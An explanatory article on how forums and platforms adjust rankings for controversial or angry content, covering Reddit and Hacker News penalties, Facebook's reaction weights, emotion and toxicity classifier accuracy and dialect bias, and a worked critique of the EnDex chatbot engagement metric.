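Blender, an open-source 3D graphics project, adapted Reddit's "hot" formula to add a heavy penalty for posts that readers clearly dislike. Posts are exempt if they have more than three-quarters as many upvotes as downvotes, so a post with 10 upvotes and 12 downvotes keeps its ordinary score. One with 10 upvotes and 20 downvotes loses six points per downvote, or 120 points in total. Since each point is worth 12.5 hours of freshness, this is like making the post two months older. The note at the top of the code describes the reverse, with downvotes counting for more when a post is controversial.

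How a forum should treat controversial posts depends on its purpose. A debating forum could reasonably promote posts that a support group would want to hide. For a score meant to correct for negative engagement, the choice depends on whether controversy attracts attention and whether controversial content does harm.

### Do flagged comments make threads grow?

If controversy made discussions grow, ranking by engagement would reward it, and there would be a good case for a penalty. Jasser and colleagues looked for this effect in 47,940 Reddit threads related to cybersecurity, each with at least 100 comments. They classed a thread as controversial if it had a flagged comment that replied directly to the post's author and appeared before the thread's activity peaked. By this definition, 23,101 threads were controversial.

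The controversial threads tended to be larger, with higher peaks and more participants. The largest had about 60,000 comments, while none of the others exceeded 25,000. Threads grew largest when most of the flagged comments came very early. Jasser and colleagues concluded that people who want to spread a message would benefit from making it controversial.

The comparison doesn't support that advice, because large threads are more likely to contain a flagged comment. Suppose every early reply to the author has a 1% chance of getting the flag. A thread with 50 such replies then has a 39% chance of counting as controversial, and one with 500 has a 99% chance. Larger threads also have more voters, so more of their comments reach the seven votes the flag requires.

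The timing is uncertain too. The study dates a flagged comment by when it was posted, but the votes that triggered the flag could have come much later, after the thread had grown. Reddit doesn't publish the times of votes, so outsiders can't check.

Even the largest thread in the study is a poor example of controversy attracting people, because it was a giveaway of a personal computer. The prize is a simpler explanation for 60,000 comments than an argument among the commenters. The largest thread without early flagged replies was also a computer giveaway.

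The paper also understates how common controversy is. It reports that about 0.06% of the authors in the data had written a flagged comment, but its own counts, 69,607 out of 1,172,886, come to about 6%. The error seems to come from putting a percent sign after the decimal 0.06.

A fairer test would compare threads that had just gained a flagged comment with threads of the same size and age that had not. Chan and colleagues did much the same with toxic and removed comments on r/popular.

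Disputed posts can attract fewer comments than well-liked ones. Hessel and Lee (2019), in *Something's Brewing! Early Prediction of Controversy-causing Posts from Discussion Features*, found that in six Reddit communities, posts with a higher share of upvotes tended to get more comments. They think this is because Reddit shows well-liked posts to more people. So a ranking that already counts downvotes may limit the reach of disputed posts without any further penalty.

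### Predicting controversy from early comments

Vote splits become reliable only after many people have seen a post. Hessel and Lee used more than 15,000 posts, from communities about subjects such as fitness, personal finance and relationships, to test whether software could identify controversial posts earlier.

They kept posts with at least 30 comments, ranked them by share of upvotes within each community, and dropped the few below 50%. They labelled the bottom quarter controversial and the top quarter non-controversial. The controversial posts had average upvote shares between 66% and 72%, above the limit for Reddit's comment flag. A team that uses a "controversy" classifier therefore needs to check what its makers counted as controversial.

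A model that used a post's text and time of posting was right 65% to 69% of the time, depending on the community, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding early comments improved accuracy significantly within three hours in five of the six communities. In AskMen, where people put questions to men, the first 15 minutes of comments were enough. The content of the comments helped most, and how quickly they arrived helped only slightly.

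The results matter for Hacker News's method because they show that the number of comments is a weak sign of controversy. Even a program that knew in advance whether a post would get more comments than usual for its community could use this to identify controversial posts only 63% to 70% of the time. Hacker News compares comments with votes, which may work better, but nobody has published a test of its accuracy.

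The models also transferred poorly between communities. One trained on AskWomen was right 55.8% of the time on AskMen, compared with 65.6% for a model trained on AskMen. This may be because different topics divide different groups. For example, living with one's parents is contentious in the personal finance community, while posts about parents' divorces cause little dispute in the relationships community. The speed and branching pattern of replies transferred better than their wording, but were less informative to begin with.

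Accuracy in ordinary use would be lower than these figures suggest, because the test left out the middle half of posts, which are the hardest to classify, and used equal numbers of controversial and uncontroversial posts. Suppose one post in ten is controversial and the model is right about 70% of posts of either kind. Out of 1,000 posts, it would flag 70 controversial ones and 270 others, so about four in five of its flags would be wrong.

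That might be acceptable for the uses Hessel and Lee suggest, such as alerting a moderator or advising a new user to qualify a post, but it would be a bad basis for automatic demotion. They also point out that controversy is "not necessarily a bad thing", because a community can benefit from arguing about a subject that deserves debate.

### What controversy penalties get wrong

One of the comments Reddit flagged as controversial in the computer giveaway was the harmless "Give it to meech Im poor". Some readers may have found it funny and others irritating, and rival entrants had an obvious reason to downvote it. A penalty based on the flag would treat this comment the same as an insult that split its readers just as evenly.

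The Hacker News penalty applied to a project that offered to get people's health records from any doctor. Its makers had presented it on the site, where it ranked 17th until its fortieth comment, then dropped out of the top 60. One of the team later commented on Shirriff's article that they had wondered why. Shirriff did not analyse the comments, so the discussion may have been heated. But a product launch also attracts questions, and every answer from the makers adds a comment without adding a vote.

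Another commenter on the article, a blogger, reported that the "flamewar" penalty had also hit their posts about gender that had led to good discussions. This case is less certain because the blogger was judging their own work, and because the site's detector for organised voting had demoted their other posts and may have been responsible here too.

Users have suggested counting commenters instead of comments. In *Tell HN*, a thread about the detector, one argued that the number of commenters should be a useful signal because a few people with strong feelings post repeatedly in a flamewar. This would help detect a quarrel between two people, but it would still give the wrong result for a launch thread where the makers answer everyone. If one maker answers one question from each of twenty people, the thread has forty comments from only twenty-one people.

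#### Dissent in a one-sided forum

The most serious mistakes involve people who disagree with the majority. *X-Posts Explained* (Guimarães and Weikum, 2021) reproduces a flagged comment from a thread about French legislators who had insulted the climate activist Greta Thunberg. The commenter asked why a 16-year-old without scientific training was taking on this role. Someone replied that she was criticising politicians' inaction, not commenting on the science. The comment is dismissive, but the exchange is an ordinary argument, and the reply answers the objection.

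Suppose a forum has 80% of its members on one side of an issue and 20% on the other, and everyone votes. A member of the minority makes a careful argument. All of the minority upvote it, and so do 30% of the majority, who think it is fair even though they disagree. The argument's upvote share is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.44, so it gets the flag. A member of the majority then posts a jibe at the minority, which avoids the flag because the whole majority upvotes it, giving it a share of 0.80.

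A cruder argument from the minority that persuaded no opponents would have a share of only 0.20 and also escape the flag, although downvotes would rank it low. In this example, the flag is applied only to the comment that persuaded some opponents. A score based on cross-group approval, meaning approval from people who usually disagree, would count that persuasion in the comment's favour. The flag doesn't depend on who cast the votes, so it can't do this, and it also misses prejudice that a whole group applauds.

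#### Are flagged comments harmful?

Guimarães and Weikum studied this more broadly, using 2016 and 2017 discussions from Reddit's communities for US politics, world news, relationships and football. They trained a model to predict from the first four comments in a chain of replies whether a later comment would be either flagged or given a net score of −4 or lower.

An earlier comment of this kind was among the strongest predictors in every community. Chains that stayed close to the original topic were less likely to produce another. Swings in sentiment, such as those accompanying strong language, predicted little. Guimarães and Weikum concluded that these comments mostly come from polarising topics, digressions and mentions of particular people, such as football players, and do not resemble trolling.

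This is useful but indirect evidence against treating the flag as a sign of abuse. Nobody rated the comments for harm, and the sentiment software scored words without their context, so it would have scored a calm insult as neutral. Combining the two groups also makes it impossible to tell how flagged comments differ from heavily downvoted ones.

Across the study's eight datasets, only 13% to 18% of flagged comments also had a net score of −4 or lower. The flag therefore adds a good deal of information to the net score, though mostly about which comments divide people. To find out which ones are abusive, a team would need readers to rate a sample of flagged and unflagged comments with similar numbers of votes.

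### Limiting reach without judging content

Defenders of these penalties reply that the penalties are not a judgement on the content. For *How Hacker News stays interesting*, Fisher (2019) asked the site's moderators why a post had sunk. They said that a moderator's penalty, the overheated-discussion detector and users' flags had all contributed, and that these were mainly a response to the discussion, "not about the article itself". Fisher seemed to accept this, since the comments included religious quarrels and people condemning their own grandparents.

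In 2019 the moderator dang argued that controversies get so many upvotes that they would take over the front page if nothing held them back. *Hacker News metrics (first rough approach)* (edwintorok, 2014) had started an earlier discussion in which dang argued that angry threads drive away thoughtful users and attract people who enjoy a fight, who then start more angry threads. The moderator gave no figures for this, but if it is right, a forum can't judge the penalty only by what happens to individual stories.

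Demoted stories also usually stay on the site. *Analyzing HN moderation & censorship* (DeVault, 2017), a review that the moderators helped to correct, reports that the automatic tools lower a post's rank or "kill" it, but never delete it. Killing is still severe, because only users who have changed a setting can see a killed post.

Critics in the 2014 discussion argued that if stories about diversity in the technology industry set off the penalties more often than other stories do, the system is biased against them, even though its code never mentions diversity. The moderator answered that the software responds to angry threads on any subject, including programming languages.

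The data behind that dispute were thin. Some keywords in the original analysis had only two to five stories, and one of the penalised "female" stories was about mice. A story on diversity had also been at the top of the site all day. The critics' principle is still sound. A forum can check for such bias by comparing how often it penalises stories on each subject, then reading a sample of the threads to see how many were really quarrels.

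It made little difference to the health-records team whether the penalty was for their project or only for the discussion, since most readers could no longer find the project. The defence is more convincing if the forum corrects mistakes quickly. According to dang, moderators review demoted threads and switch the detector off for those without a flamewar. But under the 2013 formula, a story demoted at three hours old has only 43% of its earlier score when it is restored at six, even if it has kept all its votes. It has also missed the votes it would have gained in between.

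A penalty that phased in gradually would give moderators more time to step in. DeVault also suggested a public log of moderators' actions, with reasons, so that people who had joined a discussion could see why it had disappeared.

If the discussion is the problem, a forum can also restrict it without changing the story's rank. Some users in the 2014 thread wanted Hacker News to close comments on sensitive stories and leave the stories in place. Others objected that readers then couldn't rebut a misleading article. A milder tool, which one participant said the site already had, slows arguments by hiding the reply button for a while once an exchange gets deep enough.

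## Scoring emotional tone

Counts of votes and comments don't record what people wrote. A tone rule tries to fill that gap by looking for emotion in up to three places:

| Source | How software scores it | What it tends to get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The post | A classifier estimates which emotions the writer is expressing | Anger about a wrong looks like anger at a person, and a calm insult looks harmless |
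| The replies | A classifier scores each reply, and the rule combines the results | Angry replies may attack the post or share its anger |
| One-tap reactions, such as "love" and "angry" | Each reaction has a fixed weight | People use the same icon to mean different things |

A post's wording is available as soon as someone publishes it. Replies take longer to arrive, but our two posts about water bills differ in their replies. One drew forty thank-yous and the other forty furious answers.

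Facebook had evidence that the tone of replies was worth measuring. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz) describes an internal memo from November 2018, whose author found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments were more negative. The same pattern held for 13 other publishers and websites. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that one BuzzFeed post about white people drew 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race.

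### Facebook's reaction weights

Facebook added "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" to the like button in 2016. In December 2017 it settled on the point scale for its 2018 metric, "meaningful social interactions". A like earned 1 point, a reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a "significant" comment, one with at least five or so different words, earned 30. Facebook multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.3 for strangers.

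To help set the point values, Facebook asked more than 69,000 people in five countries what kinds of feedback they found meaningful. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society told Metz that this research looked limited because the document doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. An angry-face reaction therefore earned as many points as a heart.

In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news, Nieman Lab reports. According to a memo from that November, quoted in CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon*, "angry" and "haha" reactions were much more common on content such as political misinformation and anti-vaccine posts.

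Some users were probably clicking "angry" because Facebook had no dislike button. Mark Zuckerberg had suggested using the reaction that way when a user asked for one. In December 2019 a Facebook researcher pointed out that this did the opposite of what those users wanted. An angry reaction then counted four times as much as a like, so clicking it brought them more of the posts they disliked.

In January 2020, Facebook cut all its reactions, including "angry", to 1.5 points. It kept them equal because some staff were wary of judging one emotion to be worth more than another. That September it approved unequal weights of 0 for "angry", 1 for "haha", "wow" and "sad", and 2 for "love" and "care". Staff had also considered 0.5 for "angry" and asked the communications team which number was "more externally defendable".

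After Facebook cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less "graphic violence". According to one document, users were as active as before. The results are encouraging, but Nieman Lab gives no figures for them. The September plan also changed the other reactions' weights and stopped counting deleted and single-character comments, so the change to "angry" may not explain all of the improvement.

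The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to press coverage of the fivefold weight, pointing out that every reaction got the same boost and that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". So love did far more than anger to promote posts overall. But a ranking compares individual posts, and anger can dominate the reactions to one post even if it is rare across the platform. The rarity of angry reactions may also be why Facebook could stop counting them without losing activity.

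#### What the cut to zero left in place

Suppose the posts about water bills draw the responses below. All the responses come from people equally close to the author, and every comment is long enough to be "significant". The numbers are invented, and the last two rows assume that a comment still earned 30 points.

| | Refund advice | Insult |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 60 | 20 |
| "Love" reactions | 10 | 0 |
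| "Angry" reactions | 0 | 30 |
| Significant comments | 4 | 10 |
| Points without comments, 2018 weights | 110 | 170 |
| Points without comments, late 2020 weights | 80 | 20 |
| Points with comments, 2018 weights | 230 | 470 |
| Points with comments, late 2020 weights | 200 | 320 |

If only likes and reactions count, the new weights rank the refund advice above the insult. When comments count too, the insult still ranks higher, because a furious comment earns 30 points regardless of its tone. CBS News described a December 2019 Facebook report warning that people who commented to complain didn't know that commenting would bring them more of the same.

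When Facebook set the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero, it stopped rewarding posts for causing anger but didn't penalize them, as a negative weight would have. This was sensible because the reaction is ambiguous. People click "angry" on a report of a cruel eviction because they are angry at the landlord, and a negative weight would bury the report. Even at zero, the report loses a little ground to cheerful posts, because "love" reactions still add to a post's score.

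The "haha" reaction is even harder to score. It looks friendly, and Facebook continued to give it the same weight as a like, but in July 2020 its researchers reported that viewers were much less likely to find political posts with more "haha" reactions trustworthy, important or good for their community. According to another internal note, people in Myanmar took a "haha" on a serious post as an insult. A single weight per reaction can't account for these differences, so a platform would need different weights for different countries and kinds of post.

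According to *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, a directory of the leaked documents by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, Facebook also ran an internal test that used "p(anger)", apparently the predicted probability of an angry reaction, to reduce the influence of such reactions on ranking.

### How an emotion classifier works

With reactions, users choose the label themselves. For posts and replies, software has to infer the emotion from the words. Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020), in *GoEmotions*, published a large set of examples for training such software: 58,000 English comments from Reddit, labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. They then trained a classifier on it:

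1. They sampled short comments, of up to 30 words and punctuation marks, from 482 Reddit communities, after filtering out the most offensive material.
2. Three people read each comment and ticked every emotion they thought the writer was expressing. If no two of them agreed on any emotion, two more people read it. None of them saw the author's name or the community.
3. The researchers dropped any label that only one person had chosen. They used 80% of the remaining comments to train BERT, a language model from Google, to predict the labels.
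4. They tested the finished model on another 10%, which it had not seen in training.

For each emotion k, the model produces a raw score z, which a standard function turns into a probability:

P(k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A raw score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a raw score of 2 gives 0.88. The probabilities don't have to add to 1, because a comment can express several emotions at once. A complaint, for example, might get 0.8 for anger and 0.6 for sadness. A designer can use the probabilities directly in a score or choose a cutoff above which an emotion counts as present. The chatbot metric EnDex has its own tone formula.

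#### How accurate it is

For each label, precision is the share of comments the model gave that label that the raters had also given it. Recall is the share of comments the raters gave that label that the model also found. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The last two rows of the table come from a separate version of the model that sorted comments only into broad groups.

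| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Anger | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Disgust | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Sadness | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Grief | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all 28 labels | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Any positive emotion | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Any negative emotion | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

The raters found anger in only 36 of every 100 comments that the model marked as angry. Many of the others may have been annoyed or disapproving, but counting those two emotions as anger raises the share only to 50 in 100. A penalty for anger that relied on this model would therefore often fall on comments that aren't angry. A rule that distinguishes only positive from negative is cruder but much more reliable.

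The model did best on emotions that have telltale words, such as "thanks" for gratitude. It never correctly identified grief, the rarest emotion in the data, and tended to confuse it with sadness.

Some of the errors come from the labels. At least two raters agreed on an emotion for 94% of comments, but three or more agreed for only 31%. All the raters were native English speakers from India, which Demszky and colleagues list as a possible source of bias. *Emo Pillars* (2025) describes the agreement as rather low, and the newer models it trained on the same data reached only about 0.55. It also cites an analysis showing that more labels seem to fit a comment when its context is missing. If the raters lacked that context too, a better model can't do much to correct the resulting errors.

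The GoEmotions team also removed comments they judged offensive towards an ethnicity, gender, sexual orientation or disability. This was reasonable for a public dataset, but it leaves few examples of the prejudice that a forum might want its tone rule to catch.

Errors matter less if a rule combines many replies. Suppose a classifier marks a quarter of calm replies as angry and catches two-thirds of the angry ones. The rule adds 1 for each reply that seems calm and subtracts 1 for each that seems angry. Forty thankful replies would score 30 − 10 = 20, and forty furious ones about 13 − 27 = −14, so the refund advice would still score far higher than the insult. This works only if the classifier makes mistakes at about the same rate for everyone.

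### Dialects and minority groups

Some classifiers make far more mistakes with some dialects than with others. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested emotion classifiers on African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. The researchers collected 2.7 million tweets from the Los Angeles area and used software to score how strongly each showed features of the dialect. For a sample of tweets with many of these features, they treated only the labels from African American annotators fluent in the dialect as correct.

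Models based on GPT and BERT wrongly detected anger more than twice as often in this dialect as in General American English. For SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, the error rate rose from 25% to 60%.

With SpanEmo's error rates, forty calm replies in General American English would score 20 under the rule above. Forty equally calm replies in the other dialect would score 16 − 24 = −8, so that thread would look hostile. More replies wouldn't correct this, because the mistakes all go in the same direction.

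The study also found more predicted anger in neighbourhoods with a higher proportion of Black residents, with a correlation of 0.27. People in different neighbourhoods may have had different reasons to be angry, so this is weaker evidence of bias than the comparison with annotators' labels. Since the GPT models also made the mistake found in that comparison, switching from an older classifier to a large language model is not a safe fix.

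#### Toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier works much like an emotion classifier, but it is trained on labels for whether a comment is abusive rather than what the writer felt. This makes it a better fit for the problem, because in principle it could flag a calmly worded insult but not an angry complaint about a water company.

Commercial versions still have difficulty with both tasks. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five widely used moderation services, including OpenAI's and Amazon's. The services often treated words for groups of people, such as "black", as signs of hate speech. They flagged too many reclaimed slurs (insults that the targeted group has adopted for itself) and too much counter-speech (speech that opposes hate). They also flagged too much content about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people.

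All five services also missed too much hate speech in coded language, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's did slightly better than the rest. A forum that subtracted points for toxicity could therefore penalise someone for objecting to a slur and miss a coded attack.

Moving the cutoff reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If a forum penalises only comments with a toxicity score above 0.9 instead of 0.5, it will wrongly penalise fewer people but miss more abuse. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that providers give customers better guidance on choosing a cutoff.

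### Rankings that favour positive comments

A ranking can favour a positive tone even without a rule about tone. *Understanding the Sorting Algorithm* compared the comments on one controversial Fox News article in two orders, by time and by the site's own ranking. The researchers used software that counts words in categories such as positive and negative emotion, and analysed the comments' content. The site's ranking moved positive comments up and negative ones down. The researchers suggest that this partly neutralised the site's ideological bias.

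That conclusion goes further than one article can support. Comment length and votes also affected the ranking, so the software may not have measured tone at all. Readers may simply have upvoted the cheerful comments. A positive tone also doesn't make a comment moderate. "Great news, deport them all" contains a positive word and would probably please many readers who already agreed.

The choice of ranking formula does affect tone, though. *The News Comment Gap and Algorithmic Agenda Setting in Online Forums* (2024) examined 1.2 million comments from the Austrian newspaper Der Standard and found large differences in how ranking algorithms treated comments of different sentiment. Journalists preferred positive, timely and complex comments that were direct responses, while readers favoured comments that resembled the article and came from elite authors. A newspaper that adds a tone rule may therefore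 be imposing its journalists' taste on its readers, which it has a right to do but should do knowingly.

### Anger, grief, sarcasm and polite prejudice

Tone rules are based on the assumption that harmful content comes with unpleasant emotions. This is true of the insulting post about water bills, but it may not be true of other posts in the same residents' group.

A resident writes that she is furious because the water company cut off her elderly neighbour. The replies share her anger, and most reactions are angry faces. The post, replies and reactions all point to a penalty, although nobody in the thread has attacked another resident. In the 2023 audit of Twitter, at least a quarter of the angry political tweets in the ranked feed likewise expressed no hostility towards the other side. A rule that could identify the target of the anger would do better than one that only detects anger.

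Another resident announces that a neighbour has died. People click "sad" and write that they are sorry. In GoEmotions, "sorry" is the word most strongly associated with remorse, but it is also associated with sadness, so a classifier may well misread the condolences as remorse. Whichever emotion the classifier detects, a rule that subtracts points for negative emotion would push the announcement down the feed when people needed to see it.

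Sarcasm causes the opposite error. "Thanks so much for my third wrong bill" contains the word most strongly associated with gratitude, so the classifier might give it a bonus. That does no harm when the target is a water company, but someone could also use sarcasm to mock neighbours who can't fill in a form, and people who found it funny would add "haha" reactions.

The hardest case is polite prejudice, as when a resident writes with gentle regret that families from a certain country would be happier living somewhere else. The post contains no anger, so a rule that scores only the post's own tone will pass it. A rule that scores the post by its replies will correctly lower its score if other residents reply furiously, but will raise it if the group agrees and replies with admiration. If the forum also scores each reply by its own tone, it will push down the furious objections too, and people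 who read the post will see fewer of them.

### When a tone rule is worth having

Tone rules can work on posts that have no votes, including new posts and the many comments that never get one. A classifier can score every post as soon as it appears, at little cost, and doesn't depend on readers being willing to downvote, report or hide anything. Facebook's experience suggests that even a crude rule can reduce harmful content without driving people away.

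The main objection to tone rules is that they judge a post's wording rather than its substance, which gives people a reason to change only their wording. One Polish party's social media team estimated that Facebook's 2018 ranking weights led it to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80%. A team that responsive could learn to make the same attacks in a cheerful tone. Readers might still benefit from seeing less hostile language, but the people under attack would gain very little.

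The objection is strongest against rules that penalise posts for sounding angry, since those rules also penalise justified complaints and are the easiest to evade. Facebook's decision to stop rewarding anger is less risky, because a misread post loses a bonus but isn't pushed down the ranking. Applying the same approach to comments would have removed most of the insult's score in the example above.

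Any forum that uses a classifier to score tone needs to know how often it misjudges comments by the forum's own members. The forum can ask people from each large dialect or minority group to pick out a few hundred calm comments by others in their group, then check how often the classifier marks those comments as angry or toxic. If the rates differ between groups as much as SpanEmo's did, the forum should not use the classifier to rank anyone.

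## A worked case: the EnDex chatbot metric

*EnDex* (Xu, Liu et al., 2022) trains an engagingness metric on Reddit users' reactions to each other's comments. It warns that "not all texts attracting high attention are good and ethical", and it uses all three corrections: net scores, a controversy penalty and a tone rule.

EnDex is now mainly of historical interest, because newer metrics don't learn from votes. It is still a useful example because the paper gives the whole formula with its weights, so anyone can work out how much effect the corrections have.

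### The data and the toxicity filter

The comments came from Pushshift, an archive of Reddit. *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) reports that the archive held 5.6 billion comments from 2005 to April 2019. Xu and colleagues processed about 5 million comments from 43 popular communities. Each training example pairs a comment with the one it answers, just as a chatbot's reply answers a user.

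Before scoring anything, the EnDex team removed explicitly toxic text with Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier. This keeps the worst abuse out of both the engaging and the non-engaging examples. The model was therefore trained on few toxic replies labelled as non-engaging, which gives it little basis for scoring such replies low. A developer using EnDex would need to check a chatbot's replies for toxicity separately.

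The filter also checks only wording, so a mildly worded comment that starts a furious argument can pass it. The three corrections have to handle such comments.

### Four parts and their weights

EnDex scores each comment on the reactions it received:

| Part | What it counts | Median | Weight | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies (R) | Number of replies | 1 | 3 | None |
| Attention (A) | Words in the longest reply, plus 10 for each edited reply | 18 | 3 | None |
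| Votes (V) | Upvotes minus downvotes, or 0 if Reddit flagged the comment as controversial | 2 | 1 | Net score and controversy flag |
| Emotion (E) | Probability that the replies express positive emotions, from the GoEmotions classifier | not used | 2 | Tone rule |

The word count leaves out very common words such as "the". Ignoring an adjustment for busy threads, the formula is:

score = [3 × R/(R + 1) + 3 × A/(A + 18) + V/(V + 2) + 2 × E] / 9

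The printed version doesn't divide by 9, the sum of the weights. But the scores in the paper's table run from 0 to 1, and dividing by 9 roughly reproduces them.

The fractions give diminishing returns. A comment with the median number of replies, 1, gets 0.5 for replies, and a comment with 100 replies gets 0.99. Xu and colleagues reasoned that the second comment should be more engaging, but not 99 times more.

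The corrections apply to only a third of the total weight. Votes carry 1/9, so the controversy flag can lower a comment's score by at most 0.11, and emotion carries 2/9. The number and length of replies carry the other 6/9, and a furious reply raises both just as a grateful one does. An edited reply counts as much as ten extra words, whether its writer added a source or answered people who had downvoted it.

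The tone rule is also weaker than the paper's ethics statement suggests, because it doesn't punish posts that prompt negative emotions, as the statement claims. The formula only adds up positive emotions, so angry replies count as zero, the same as neutral ones. Facebook made the same choice when it cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero.

### A quarrel and a friendly comment

Suppose one comment starts a quarrel of 20 replies, the longest 200 words, and Reddit flags the comment as controversial. Another comment gets two friendly replies and a net score of 8. Nobody edits a reply in either thread.

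| Part | Quarrel | Points | Friendly comment | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 20 | 2.86 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Attention | 200 words | 2.75 | 12 words | 1.20 |
| Votes | 0, because of the flag | 0 | 8 | 0.80 |
| Emotion | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 1.40 |
| **Total out of 9** | | **5.71** | | **5.40** |
| **Score** | | **0.63** | | **0.60** |

The corrections work as intended here. The flag removes all of the quarrel's vote points, and the tone rule gives it almost nothing. The quarrel still scores higher because angry people wrote many replies, including at least one long one. A flagged comment with no positive replies can score close to 0.67 this way.

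With a vote weight of 2 instead of 1, the friendly comment would lead by 0.62 to 0.57. Xu and colleagues don't explain their choice of weights, though they invite others to tune them. A designer could also apply the flag to the whole score, for instance by halving it. That would lower the quarrel's score to 0.32, but mistaken flags would do far more damage.

It is unclear how EnDex would label either comment. It labels a comment engaging if its score is more than one standard deviation above the average, labels it non-engaging if the score is more than one below, and discards the rest. The paper gives neither the overall average nor the standard deviation, so readers can't calculate the cutoffs. The engaging examples averaged 0.71 and the non-engaging ones 0.26, which suggests that EnDex would either label these two comments engaging or discard them.

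#### Adjusting for busy threads

Comments in busy threads get more votes and replies simply because more people see them. To allow for this, EnDex measures a thread's popularity as twice the number of replies to the parent comment plus the parent's votes. It then adjusts the reply count and the vote score before putting them into the formula. If a thread is k times as popular as the median one, and m is the median of the count being adjusted, the printed adjustment amounts to:

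adjusted x = x + x² / (k × m)

Two replies become 6 in a median thread but only 2.4 in a thread ten times as popular.

This can change which comment scores higher. If both were in median threads, the friendly one would score 0.68 and the quarrel 0.65, but the quarrel would still score higher if both were in threads at least three times as popular as the median.

### How a disliked comment can gain points

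The adjustment squares the vote score, and the square of a negative number is positive. In a median thread, a comment with a net score of −10 gets −10 + 100/2 = +40. The friendly comment, at +8, gets 8 + 64/2 = +40. Under the printed formulas, a comment that readers clearly rejected gets as much for its votes as one they liked.

Negative scores cause trouble even without the adjustment, because x/(x + 2) behaves sensibly only when x is zero or more:

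| Net score | Vote part without the adjustment | Vote part with it, in a median thread |
|---|---|---|
| +8 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1.00 | −0.33 |
| −2 | Division by zero | 0 |
| −5 | 1.67 | 0.79 |
| −10 | 1.25 | 0.95 |

Any unadjusted score below −2 takes this part above 1, a value no positive score can reach. The two faults can also combine. In a thread ten times as popular as the median, the adjustment turns −10 into −5, and the fraction turns −5 into 1.67.

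Setting negative scores to zero before either step would prevent all of this. The paper doesn't mention doing so, but the released code might do it. Before reusing the formulas, readers can check the official EnDex repository, which is listed under the GitHub user gxxu-ml.

The published standard deviations for the vote parts of the training examples are 0.27 and 0.29, so very large values must have been rare or absent. But a disliked comment with a vote part of 0.95 would not stand out in those figures.

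Even if the code sets negative scores to zero, downvotes can only cancel a comment's vote points. A comment at −40 would get the same vote points as one that nobody had voted on, and could still earn up to eight-ninths of the total from its replies.

The same table has another figure that can't be right. It gives the reply part of the non-engaging examples a standard deviation of 0.980, but numbers between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5. This is most likely a typo for 0.098. The popularity measure could also be the cause, since it includes the parent comment's votes. If enough people downvoted the parent, the thread's popularity would be zero or negative, and the adjusted reply count could fall outside its normal range.

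### One score instead of two vote counts

Xu and colleagues describe subtracting downvotes from upvotes, but Reddit had already done this. For each comment in the archive, Baumgartner and colleagues list a net score and a number showing whether the comment is controversial, but no separate count of downvotes. Reddit also "fuzzes" the score, altering it slightly to hinder spam bots.

Reddit once made separate counts available for comments through a popular browser add-on. The Daily Dot's *Why Reddit users hate the site's new voting system* reported their removal. The counts were partly fake because Reddit added false votes to confuse cheats. A staff member explained that this made popular posts all seem to drift towards 55% approval, and that accurate numbers would have made it easy to work out how Reddit caught cheats.

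Without the missing counts, a designer can't calculate the share of upvotes or the lower confidence bound, or make a downvote count for more than an upvote. The controversy flag is the only sign of how divided the voters were, so including it was sensible, even though EnDex gives it very little influence.

Researchers can no longer rebuild the dataset from its original source. CDSC's *Utilities for Reddit Data Science* (2026) notes that Pushshift's file archive has been gone since Reddit cut off outside access in 2023, and directs researchers to copies shared by torrent.

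### Training and comparison with human ratings

After discarding the middle, Xu and colleagues had 40,162 engaging and 40,162 non-engaging examples. They used these to train RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook, to predict the label from the text. The finished metric takes only a reply and the message before it as input, without any votes or reactions, so the corrections can influence it only by changing which examples it learned from. If the engaging examples include quarrels, the model learns to give high scores to the kind of comment that starts them.

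They also trained a second version, adding artificial bad replies to the non-engaging examples. They made these replies by inserting or deleting words at random, copying text, or using generic answers.

The table shows rank correlations with human ratings on five test sets. The EnDex figures are averages over ten training runs. USL-H is an older metric that combines classifiers for whether a reply is understandable, sensible and likable. The simple rules either count the less common words in a reply or check whether it contains a question.

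| Test set | EnDex | EnDex with artificial bad replies | USL-H | Better of the two simple rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BETTER (human conversations) | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| PredEng-600 (half chatbot replies) | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| FED (human and chatbot replies) | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| RED-Test (Reddit comments) | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| GRADE (ratings of coherence) | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.01 |

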